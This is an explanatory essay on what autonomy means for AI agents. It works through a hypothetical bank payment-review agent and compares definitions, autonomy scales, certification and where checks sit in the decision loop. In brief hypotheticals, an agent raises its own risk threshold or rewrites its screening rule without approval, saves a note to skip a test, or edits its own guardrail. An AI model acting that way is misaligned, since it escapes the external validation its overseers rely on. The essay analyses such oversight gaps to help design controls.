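# Autonomy in AI agents: what it means, and which decisions a self-revising agent may take unchecked

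## Agents, roles, capabilities and the decision loop

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models, observes an environment and acts in it towards a goal. The environment can be a code repository, a web browser, a company's accounts or a factory floor. Most current agents combine a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes two patterns that dominated company use by mid-2026. Companies gave their own staff wide-ranging agents for coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a test could check the output. Agents that dealt with customers had much narrower jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents.

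Developers and researchers call AI agents autonomous, but they use the word in conflicting senses. The disagreement matters in practice because an agent acts, observes the result and changes what it does next, often without any outside person or program checking the change. Some changes matter for only a few seconds, while others affect how the agent makes every later decision. Deciding which changes an agent may make unchecked requires terms for what an agent is, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, and where in its operation somebody could stop it.

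### What counts as an agent

Artificial intelligence inherited a very wide definition of an agent. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig count anything as an agent if people can describe it as taking in information about its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators. A person qualifies, with eyes as sensors and hands as actuators, and so does a program that receives keystrokes and network packets and writes files in response. They describe an agent's behaviour as a mathematical function from percept sequences (everything the agent has perceived so far) to actions. A pocket calculator fits this description, since it receives "2 + 2 =" and displays 4. Russell and Norvig accept this, but add that describing a calculator this way would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to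 divide the world into agents and non-agents.

That is little use to someone who must decide which software needs supervision, and other definitions set stricter conditions. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, ask for four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
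- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it responds in good time to changes in its environment;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, use a version of this list to argue that a thermostat is not an agent. They accept that it is autonomous, since it senses a room and controls the heating without anyone directing it, but they say its action is not flexible because it takes no initiative and interacts with no one.

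Those definitions predate language models. Today, whether a system is called an agent depends on who directs the steps, and usage has not settled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Reid and colleagues require a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) applies the term more broadly, to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools.

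Whether a fixed workflow that calls a model contains an agent depends on the definition. Suppose a program collects each incoming customer e-mail, has a language model label it as a complaint, an invoice or a query, and forwards it to the matching department. Under Weber's definition, the model call is an agent inside a prescribed process. Reid and colleagues would say there is no agent, because the program never returns the outcome to the model for another attempt. OpenAI's definition could include the e-mail sorter, while Anthropic's would exclude it.

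*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a five-level scale of how much the model controls the program. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The e-mail sorter is at the second level, a "router", because people wrote all the branches and the model picks one. At the third level, the model chooses a tool and its inputs. The fourth level is multi-step agents, in which the model also controls whether the program continues. At the fifth level, the model writes new code and runs it.

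The move to a multi-step agent matters most for supervision. The designer of the e-mail sorter can write down every path before the program runs and put a check on any of them. Nobody can do this when the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last, because the sequence does not exist until the system runs. Users can also struggle with such agents. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how far it would go. The thermostat has no AI model and poses none of these problems, but the e-mail sorter would begin to pose them if its designer let the model choose what happens after the label.

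### Capability, permitted scope and role

An agent's capability is what it is technically able to do. Its permitted scope is the set of decisions it is allowed to take and carry out. The two can easily differ. For example, an agent that holds a password to an accounts database is capable of deleting records, even if its instructions only allow it to read them.

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis makes a related distinction between physical constraints and norms. A concrete barrier stops a car, while a red light prohibits the car from moving but leaves it able to. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Sifakis notes that an agent may break a norm when it gives priority to another goal, but the action remains prohibited. A written instruction to a model works like the red light, and a withheld password works like the barrier. Human institutions can rely heavily on norms because people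 who break them risk a penalty. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives, or face penalties as human decision makers do. An organisation that limits an agent only by instruction therefore has less to rely on than it would with an employee.

An agent's permitted scope is also separate from how independently it works within that scope. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and an agent with wide authority may still carry out its decisions under close supervision. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' account of autonomy in terms of user involvement, data protection law, the EU's AI Act and internal security policies limit an agent's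 scope by restricting which data and systems it may reach and by reserving some decisions for people. Restricting access usually removes a capability, but reserving a decision may leave the capability in place.

A role is an agent's place in a larger system, defined by its duties, its permissions and what it may ask of others. The idea comes from Gaia, a design method. In *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny (2000) treat a system of several agents as an organisation of interacting roles. Their shorter account of the method, *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, compares a role to an office such as prime minister. Different people can hold the office over time, and one person can hold several offices.

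Their worked example is a role called CoffeeFiller. Its permissions let it read which coffee machine it serves and whether the machine is full or empty, and let it change the recorded stock level. Liveness responsibilities are tasks the role must carry out, here filling the pot when it is empty and telling the workers when fresh coffee is ready. Safety responsibilities are conditions the role must always maintain, here that the stock never runs out. For an agent that trades online, Wooldridge and colleagues suggest the condition that it never spends more than its allocation. Protocols define how the role interacts with other roles.

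In *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Internet Applications*, Zambonelli, Jennings and colleagues describe Gaia's roles with a fourth component, activities, meaning the work the role carries out. Their example is a conference that selects papers. The reviewer role has permission to read an assigned paper and write the review form. Its activities are to receive the paper, review it and return the form, and its responsibility is to do so on time. A protocol governs how it hands the form to the role that allocated the paper. They note that Gaia assumes cooperative agents that the designer knows in advance, so nothing in the method prevents authors from having their own agents take the reviewer role for their papers.

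Sifakis divides an agent's equipment into four faculties. Capabilities make an action feasible, competencies are powers of reasoning, aptitudes are skills of communication and negotiation, and authority is the agent's standing towards other agents, including what it may require of them. A broker needs the competence to analyse a deal, the aptitude to negotiate it, and the authority to execute transactions within set limits. This account covers rank more fully than Gaia does, since an agent that acts as a judge or an orchestrator can bind other agents, and a list of its own permissions would not show that. Sifakis also counts a driving licence as a capability, which could mislead. On the definitions above, a licence is evidence of capability and a ground for permission, because a car that can drive on a motorway can do so without one.

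### An agent that reviews held payments

Suppose a bank's software holds outgoing payments that look unusual. An agent reviews the held payments one at a time. It reads each payment's details and looks up the payer and the recipient in the bank's records. A screening rule turns this information into a risk score between 0 and 100. The agent compares the score with a risk threshold, set at 40 when the bank installs the system. Payments it does not release stay on hold for the bank's staff.

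The agent has four capabilities beyond reading and scoring:

- It can release a payment, after which the money leaves the bank.
- It can retry a lookup that failed, for instance because a database did not respond.
- It can move its own risk threshold, say from 40 to 50, and the new figure then applies to the payments that follow.
- It can rewrite the screening rule, for instance by dropping the age of the recipient's account from the score.

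These are things the agent is able to do. How many of them belong in its permitted scope is for the bank to settle.

### One turn of the decision loop

The decision loop is the cycle in which an agent observes, chooses, acts and observes the result. Verbs such as "choose" and "plan" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues say an agent plans when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a person had produced them, without implying that the agent has understanding or intent.

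In Sifakis's version of the cycle, the agent first converts raw input into a description of the current state. It then predicts what might follow from that state and the actions it could take, compares possible plans and selects one. It executes only the first action of that plan, observes what has changed and starts the cycle again, so the rest of the plan is provisional.

When an agent runs on a language model, choosing and acting happen in different pieces of software. The model can only produce text, so to use a tool it outputs a call that names the tool and supplies the inputs. Weber explains that the surrounding system executes the call because that system holds the credentials and the code. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the harness. Every turn therefore has an interval between the model's choice of an action and the execution of that action.

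With a held payment of 4,800 euros to a new supplier, for example, the turn begins when the harness passes the payment's details and the lookup results to the model. At this point, *before the plan*, a program could confirm that the lookup results come from the bank's records, or send all payments above a certain sum straight to staff, so that the agent never considers them. Such a check controls what the agent has to work with, but it cannot catch a bad choice because the agent has not made one yet.

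The model then produces a plan and, as its next step, a call to release the payment. The harness has received the call but not executed it, so a check *before the action* can examine the exact call while the harness waits for the result. Weber describes several such checks. In products sold as copilots, users typically confirm actions step by step. Automated workflows may have checkpoints where a person inspects intermediate results, either every time or only when the system flags a decision as critical or its confidence falls below a set level. Guardrail agents test other agents' inputs and outputs against safety rules or access rights, and block or modify any that break them. Weber also finds that vendors' switch from the label "copilot" to "agent" coincided with a switch to showing users only the outcome of the several steps the model plans and executes.

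What is checked matters as much as where in the decision loop the check happens. An approved plan is only a forecast of what the agent will do, since the agent may drop the rest of the plan after seeing the first result. Approving a single call is more binding, but less so when the call runs code the model has just written, because that code can contain any number of actions.

Once the harness has executed the call, the money has usually gone. A check *after the action* can still find a mistake, and the bank may be able to recall the payment. Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent a failure from controls that detect one under way and limit its consequences, and a check at this point is usually of the second kind. But if the bank sends out released payments in an hourly batch, a check between the release and the batch can prevent the failure, because it comes after the agent's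 action but before the money moves.

External validation is a check made before a decision takes effect, by something other than the deciding component and outside its control. The checker may be a person, another model or a short program, but the decider must not be able to dictate its verdict. A guardrail fails this condition if the agent can edit the guardrail's instructions, and a conference reviewer fails it if the reviewer is the author's own agent. Accountants and auditors call this principle separation of duties, and Reid and colleagues recommend extending it to agents, so that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action. A decision that takes effect without external validation is an unchecked decision. The term does not describe quality, since an unchecked decision can be correct and an external check can be careless.

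### Revision within a task and persistent revision

An agent that repeats the decision loop will revise its next action or its plan in response to results. Russell and Norvig imagine a program that scans the internet for news and has to change its plans when the connection to one source goes down. This is revision within a task, and once the task ends the agent is as it was before.

In persistent revision, an agent changes its own memory, instructions, tools, code or model weights (the numbers set by training), and the change outlasts the task. Sifakis gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose map is several years old. The vehicle can steer around one closed road without changing itself. If it recognises that the map is out of date and updates it, the vehicle will drive differently on every later trip. Many parts of a modern agent can change this way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous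 Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists the model, the prompt, the tools, the configuration, persistent memory, learned skills, the routing of tasks, subagents and the harness.

The size of a change does not determine whether it is persistent. A coding agent may rewrite its whole plan ten times in an afternoon without making any lasting change to itself. But if it saves a one-line note that a certain test is unreliable and can be skipped, and later sessions load that note, it has made a persistent revision.

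*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) supplies a notation that makes the difference exact. A decision point is a triple *d* = (*X*, *I*, *J*), where *X* is the set of admissible options, *I* is the information available at the time, and *J* is a criterion that scores the options. A decider is any map *δ* from *I* to *X*, whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model does the mapping. This separates the question of who decides from the question of who may change the decider. For a held payment, *X* contains "release" and "keep on hold", and *I* contains the payment's details and the lookup results. When the agent retries a failed lookup, it improves *I* for that payment but does not change *δ*. When it moves the threshold from 40 to 50, it replaces *δ*, and a later payment with a score of 45, which would have stayed on hold, is now released.

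## Autonomy as acting without the user

Suppose a bank employee gives the payments agent a batch of held payments each morning. The bank could have the agent ask her before every release, ask her only about payments above 10,000 euros, or release them all without asking. The model, tools and records are the same in all three arrangements. On the most common definition of autonomy, the agent is least autonomous in the first arrangement and most autonomous in the third, because an agent is more autonomous when its user has less to do.

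*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the fullest version of this definition. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever issues the initial request, and involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. The paper measures capability by benchmark performance, and it argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined.

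This view is practical because a company that buys access to a model has little control over its capability but can decide when the agent must stop and ask. The view also makes somebody answerable when an agent acts alone, since people built or configured it to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) draws a related distinction between what an agent can do and how much autonomy an organisation will take responsibility for.

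Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. An agent that can call only a calculator has low agency, but it can have high autonomy if it runs in the background and processes many calculations unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adds a separate five-level scale for agency and includes reversibility in it. A designer can require an employee to approve a payment when setting the agent's autonomy, but whether the bank can recall the payment depends on the payment itself.

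### From undersea robots to driving levels

People were grading automation by level long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation, from people doing everything to the machine performing the whole task alone. They did not expect machines to reach the tenth level soon, because nobody yet knew how to build such robots. They recommended adding modest computer aids to remotely operated machines and leaving at least the higher-level planning and decisions to people.

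The best-known descendant is the scale for road vehicles. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the technology supports a driver who must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. The top three levels differ in where the system can drive and who takes over when it cannot continue.

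Engineers call the first of these the operational design domain. ANSI's *Defining Automated Driving Systems in SAE J 3016-2021* (2018) explains it as the conditions in which a feature is meant to work, which can include limits on geography, traffic, speed and road type. Level 3 and 4 systems operate within such limits, while a Level 5 system has an unlimited domain.

The second is the fallback, which in driving means bringing the vehicle to safety after a failure or when it leaves the domain. At Level 3 a person in the vehicle must do this, and at Level 4 the system must do it. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the examples of a Level 3 feature that might drive in heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways and a Level 4 feature that might drive within a mapped city centre.

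Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, discussed the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A Level 3 vehicle may sometimes pull over by itself after a failure, but it remains at Level 3 because it is not guaranteed to do so, for instance on a bridge with no hard shoulder. Wendling also described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car. The vehicle is at Level 3 if a remote employee steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, and at Level 4 if the employee only sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre.

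Two rules in the standard are also useful for AI agents. The level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. The level also depends on the role the design gives each party, not on what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. The standard discourages the term "autonomous vehicle" because, as ANSI explains, even highly independent vehicles will rely on communication and cooperation with outside entities.

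### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define each of their five levels by the role it leaves to the user. They illustrate the levels with one agent, which shares a computer with the user and can operate the graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks the agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

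At **Level 1**, the user is the operator, who divides the request into smaller tasks and does much of the work. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on demand and offers completions when the user writes code to analyse data. It takes only actions that the user has invoked or approved, and the user makes judgements such as which data sources to trust. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise.

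At **Level 2**, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly and divides the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses datasets, and both add findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any point, for instance if the agent repeats the same search endlessly or invents references.

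**At Level 3, the user is a consultant** and the agent now leads. The agent still presents a plan, but the user asks for changes instead of making them. If the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis begins, the agent removes the analysis step and produces a new plan. It asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request revisions, but may have no way to take over.

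At **Level 4**, the user is an approver and can specify before the work starts which actions need approval. The agent shows its plan for information only, chooses its own datasets, and returns to the user when it needs a password, an access key or a sign-off. Before writing the final document, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed format and waits for a yes or no, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the document.

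At **Level 5**, the user is an observer. The agent delivers a finished report, with code and figures, and works around obstacles by itself. The user can read its activity logs and shut it down, but cannot give it input. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps. They think Level 5 may be justified where developers can show that user intervention makes the result worse, or where a closed environment keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

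Each level needs different controls. Feng and colleagues list them with example systems, classified from public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025:

| Level | User's role | Controls the design must include | Example systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Planning by the user; invocation or approval before actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
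| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' own agents by risk, adopts the five-level scale and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the scale to 30 widely used agents, using public documentation without running its own tests.

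Their results support the claim that autonomy is a design choice. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet can both act on websites, but Staufer and colleagues place them at different levels. ChatGPT Agent is at Levels 2 to 4 because it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Comet is at Levels 4 to 5 because it proceeds without such approvals once it has started. They also found that one product can cover several levels. An ordinary chat may be at Level 1 while the same product's "deep research" mode is at Levels 3 to 5. Platforms on which companies build agents offer AI help at Levels 1 to 2 during design, but the finished agents often run at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new e-mail or a database change.

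Like the driving levels, these levels describe how a system is designed, not how people use it. A user who approves every request without reading it still counts as an approver. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of Level 4.

### Testing and certifying a level

If autonomy is separate from capability, an ordinary benchmark score cannot reveal an agent's level. Reading the agent's code is a cheap first step, but it does not capture how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", which looks for the least user involvement with which an agent can succeed:

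1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold *T*, such as a minimum accuracy or completion rate. The agent first attempts the tasks without any help. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, a standby user joins in. This can be a person or another AI agent. In the next round the user gives only the help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting proposals. If the agent still falls short, the user adds Level 3 help, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. The user records every intervention.
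3. The evaluator assigns a level from the records of the round in which the agent reached *T*.

Reaching a Level 1 verdict this way takes five rounds. To save money, an evaluator can start at the level they expect, then reduce the help if the agent succeeds or increase it if the agent fails.

The procedure does not fit the definition very well, because how much help an agent needs depends partly on its capability. Suppose two agents have the same design and neither ever consults its user. The stronger one passes the first round alone and receives Level 5. The weaker one fails that round and cannot receive Level 5, although its developers gave its user no larger role. Raising *T* can also lower the level of an agent that nobody has altered. An agent that normally consults its user but carries on when nobody replies, however, could pass the first round and receive Level 5. The test is better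 understood as finding the highest level at which an agent can do the tasks acceptably, which may not be the level at which its developers let it work.

Feng and colleagues would use such evaluations to support autonomy certificates, which are digital documents that set the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. A third party would issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

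To obtain a certificate, the developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modeled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The autonomy case must show that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. It sets out objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, supporting evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The third party runs its own private tests and issues the certificate if the agent passes. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent or case.

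A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues cite as examples adding a tool that can alter a database and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then reapply, though the review may be quicker if the change is minor.

A low certified level would not show that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues make this point themselves, comparing a Level 5 agent that can earn money alone with a Level 4 agent that needs one simple approval first. The Level 4 agent would fail the task in a safety test that allowed no user help, so the test might rate it safer, but the two pose similar risks in practice.

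### Grading autonomy by tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt the driving levels into a scale based on which tasks a system can do without oversight from its principal, the person or system that directs it:

- A.0, no autonomy: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
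- A.1, restricted: it can do a single task automatically, and everything else happens under direct oversight.
- A.2, partial: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control.
- A.3, intermediate: it can do most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
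- A.5, full: it can do all tasks without oversight or control.

They place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the Go-playing program AlphaGo at A.3, and a Waymo self-driving car at A.4.

This scale and Feng and colleagues' scale can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. The background calculator does one task, so it is at A.1, but its user only observes, which puts it at or near Level 5. A research agent that could do most of its work alone is at A.3 or above, but it is at Level 1 if its developers make it seek approval before every step. The scales also differ on AlphaGo, though less sharply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it an intermediate score partly because people must start and end its games and handle technical problems. But nobody approves its moves during a game, so the people watching would be observers by Feng and colleagues' criteria.

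According to Lassiter and Bent, the difference arises because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the agent's task performance, while Feng and colleagues grade the user's role. They add that most evaluations of autonomy, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, rely on capability benchmarks. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the definitions of several A levels also include what the principal must do. The scale therefore combines what a system could do alone with how much oversight remains, even though a highly capable system can still work under tight supervision.

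Translating between the scales is therefore risky. Staufer and colleagues equate A.3 with Level 2, where user and agent plan and work together. But an agent that does most of a task and asks for input on critical decisions could equally fit Level 3, or Level 4 if the user's only input is approval.

The two scales help the bank with different decisions. To decide whether to drop the approval step for small payments, the bank needs to know how well the agent does without supervision, which is closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade. Feng and colleagues' scale is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what part the employee had in last month's releases. The two papers largely agree about the top level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy as a goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning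 that it reliably acts as people intend.

### AI users and agents that change themselves

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot calls a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. An agent can therefore score low on autonomy with no person involved. Suppose the bank replaces its employee with a second agent, which hands over the held payments and approves each release. The payments agent is still at Level 1, as it was when a person approved every release, but now nobody at the bank sees the payments go out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the same gap, since they also allow the principal to be an AI system.

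A defender of the definition can reply that the bank should rate the two agents together. The user of the combined system is the person who started it, and if that person can only watch, the system is at Level 5. This is a good answer, although it is harder to apply when an incoming e-mail starts the work. The payments agent's low score on its own still means something, because a second agent can provide external validation if the first does not control it. But readers cannot tell from a level alone whether a person or a program gives the approval, so anyone who publishes a level should also name the user.

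Persistent revision is a harder problem for the definition. Two versions of the payments agent might both ask the employee about sums above 10,000 euros and release smaller ones on their own. One has a fixed risk threshold, while the other can raise its threshold without asking and so release more of the small payments. Both are at Level 4 because the employee has the same role in each. A Level 1 agent could likewise save notes that alter its later suggestions, while a Level 5 agent might never change.

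Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also adapts the driving levels and describes a fully autonomous agent as one that may generate and revise its own goals. The example is a digital agronomist that manages planting and harvests and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight. Because self-revision appears only at the highest level, this scale has no obvious place for an agent that seeks approval for every payment but edits its own screening rule.

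In Feng and colleagues' framework, a Level 4 user can set the conditions for approval, so one response would be for the bank to require approval for any change to the threshold. However, the agent would still be at Level 4 if the bank forgot to add this condition.

A certificate covers a particular model, set of prompts and set of tools, so an agent that rewrote its own prompt could invalidate its certificate even if its user had approved the change. Reviewing the agent after each change would work if changes were rare and visible. But an agent that adjusted its threshold every hour might need a new review every hour, and somebody would have to notice each adjustment. Feng and colleagues do not mention memory among their examples of technical specifications, so it is unclear whether a saved note would count as one.

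They could also answer that self-revision belongs to agency, which in their account already includes the ability to modify an environment through tools. That would keep their definition of autonomy consistent. The bank would then need to record both when its agent must involve the employee and which parts of itself the agent can change.

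## Autonomy as authority to revise the system's own decisions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international technical standard, defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended field of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Releasing every payment without asking the bank's employee would therefore not make the payments agent autonomous, though many people would call it that. Under the standard, a system that runs without human intervention under specified conditions is automated, and a system that operates under outside intervention, control or oversight is heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous. The standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity, so an autonomous AI agent would be a special case.

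On this definition, the payments agent stays automated even if the bank lets it move its threshold and rewrite its screening rule, because it would still review held payments with the goal of releasing the legitimate ones. It would become autonomous if it started deciding loan applications on its own initiative, or if it replaced its goal with clearing the queue as fast as possible.

Few, if any, deployed systems would qualify. The coding, research and customer-service agents that companies use get their goals and field of work from a developer or user. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) rejects the word "autonomous" for road vehicles partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern themselves. ISO/IEC (2023), in a draft specification on the controllability of AI systems, describes heteronomous (non-autonomous) systems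 as ranging from direct control to no external control. A system can therefore run without external control and still not be autonomous in ISO's sense.

Other definitions contradict this one. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, notes that the German engineering academy acatech requires an autonomous system to pursue a predetermined goal, and that a framework from the US standards institute NIST refers to goals assigned by human operators or another system. It also raises the question of how far a system could choose its "own" goal, given that people build it for their own reasons.

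The ISO definition identifies the change that would worry a supervisor most, an agent altering its own remit. But it puts almost every system now in use in the same category, so it cannot help the bank decide whether its agent should control the threshold or the rule. A six-level scale in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has a similar weakness, because self-modification appears only at the top level. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) treats autonomy more as a matter of degree. It includes goal management and self-adaptation as two aspects of autonomy, alongside perception, reflection and planning, and develops the idea by comparing five systems, from a thermostat to a self-driving car.

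### Doing a job and having the right to change it

In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Cheng Tan, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, grades systems directly by how much authority they have to revise their own decisions. Companies call databases, operating systems and clouds "AI-native" but mean something different each time. Tan wants to give the term one meaning, based on who may change a system's decisions.

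The argument depends on separating occupancy, meaning who executes a decision, from revision authority, meaning who may change how the system makes it. Tan's main example is a cache, a small, fast store that must discard something whenever it is full. A company can train a neural network to choose what to discard. The network then makes that choice repeatedly, but engineers installed it and must retrain it when usage changes. On Tan's view, the network has no autonomy at all, because "occupancy without revision authority is not autonomy."

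By the same reasoning, a driverless car that runs fixed software has no autonomy either. Tan places the autonomy in the loop around the fleet, in which the manufacturer collects driving data, derives new software, tests it in simulation and sends it to the cars. This sounds odd, since the car drives itself, but it explains why an auditor who examines only the payments agent could miss something. If a separate program retunes the agent every night, the two together have an authority that isn't visible in either one alone.

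### Purpose and the four levels below it

The notation introduced earlier describes a decision point by its options, its information and its scoring criterion. Tan adds an order among decision points. One decision dominates another if its outcome determines the options, the information or the criterion of the other. Sorting decisions by when they become fixed then gives four levels inside the system, with purpose above them:

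| Level | What the decision settles | Example from computer systems | Equivalent for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for and what counts as correct | 99.9% of requests must finish within 2 milliseconds | Stop fraud without delaying honest customers |
| Design | Components, interfaces, objective, and conditions that must always hold | Which data the cache's discarding rule can see | One risk score from 0 to 100, which a threshold then tests |
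| Implementation | The program behind a fixed interface | Which discarding methods the code contains | The code of the screening rule |
| Policy | The settings that the program exposes | Discard the least recently used item, chosen by a switch | A threshold of 40 |
| Runtime | One application of the policy | Discard this item now | Release this payment |

The choice at each level is limited to the options defined by the level above. A design *D* determines the set *P*(*D*) of programs that fit it. A program *p* from that set determines the family Θ(*p*) of policies it can express. A policy *θ* from that family maps the system's state and the information it observes to an action. At the bank, the design specifies a single score and a threshold, the program allows any threshold from 0 to 100, and the chosen threshold of 40 determines which payments the agent releases.

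Tan argues that the four levels below purpose cover every decision inside a system. A decision fixed only when the system runs is a runtime decision. A decision fixed earlier belongs to policy if someone can revise it without changing the code. A change to the code belongs to implementation if it respects the existing interfaces, objective and invariants (the conditions that must always hold), and to design if it does not.

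Two kinds of decision fall outside the levels. Allocation decisions determine who or what decides at each point, such as having an agent propose thresholds and staff approve them. Verification decisions determine which checks a revision must pass before it goes live, how to reverse it, and what to monitor afterwards.

The more often a level makes decisions, the less each one matters. In the systems Tan has in mind, runtime decisions take nanoseconds to milliseconds and matter little individually, while design decisions take months and matter enormously. A decision-maker that needs a lot of compute, such as a large model, is practical only where decisions are infrequent. Tan therefore wants AI to write and tune the code, and ordinary compiled code to make the runtime decisions.

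That advice is better suited to managing a cache than to reviewing bank payments. A held payment can wait the few seconds a language model needs to review it, and one wrong release can cost a customer their savings.

### Three grades, each with a weak and a strong form

Adaptation, in Tan's sense, means revising the choice at one level in response to new information while the levels above stay fixed. Runtime decisions cannot adapt, because each is over as soon as the system makes it. A system's grade depends on the highest level at which an AI can adapt by itself:

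- **Self-tuning:** the AI revises policy within the family that the current program offers. An example is a cloud service that adjusts its number of servers using a forecasting model. Tan places almost every adaptive system built before language-model coding agents at this grade or below.
- **Self-rewriting:** the AI writes a new program behind the same interfaces, for instance by replacing a threshold rule with a small decision tree.
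- **Self-architecting:** the AI revises the design, and only the purpose remains outside its authority. Tan calls this grade aspirational.

Authority to revise decisions at one level includes authority to revise those at lower levels. An agent that writes a new screening program has to choose its initial threshold, so the bank cannot coherently let an agent rewrite the program while forbidding it to change the threshold.

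Each grade has a weak form, in which the AI can make the revision but a person or a schedule starts it, and a strong form, in which the AI also detects when a revision is needed. An engineer who asks a coding agent to rewrite the code that decides what a cache discards has a weak self-rewriting system. The system becomes strong if a monitor detects that usage has changed and starts the rewrite itself. According to Tan, most of the benefit comes from this automatic triggering, because code that takes little effort to write does not help until somebody notices that the old code has stopped working.

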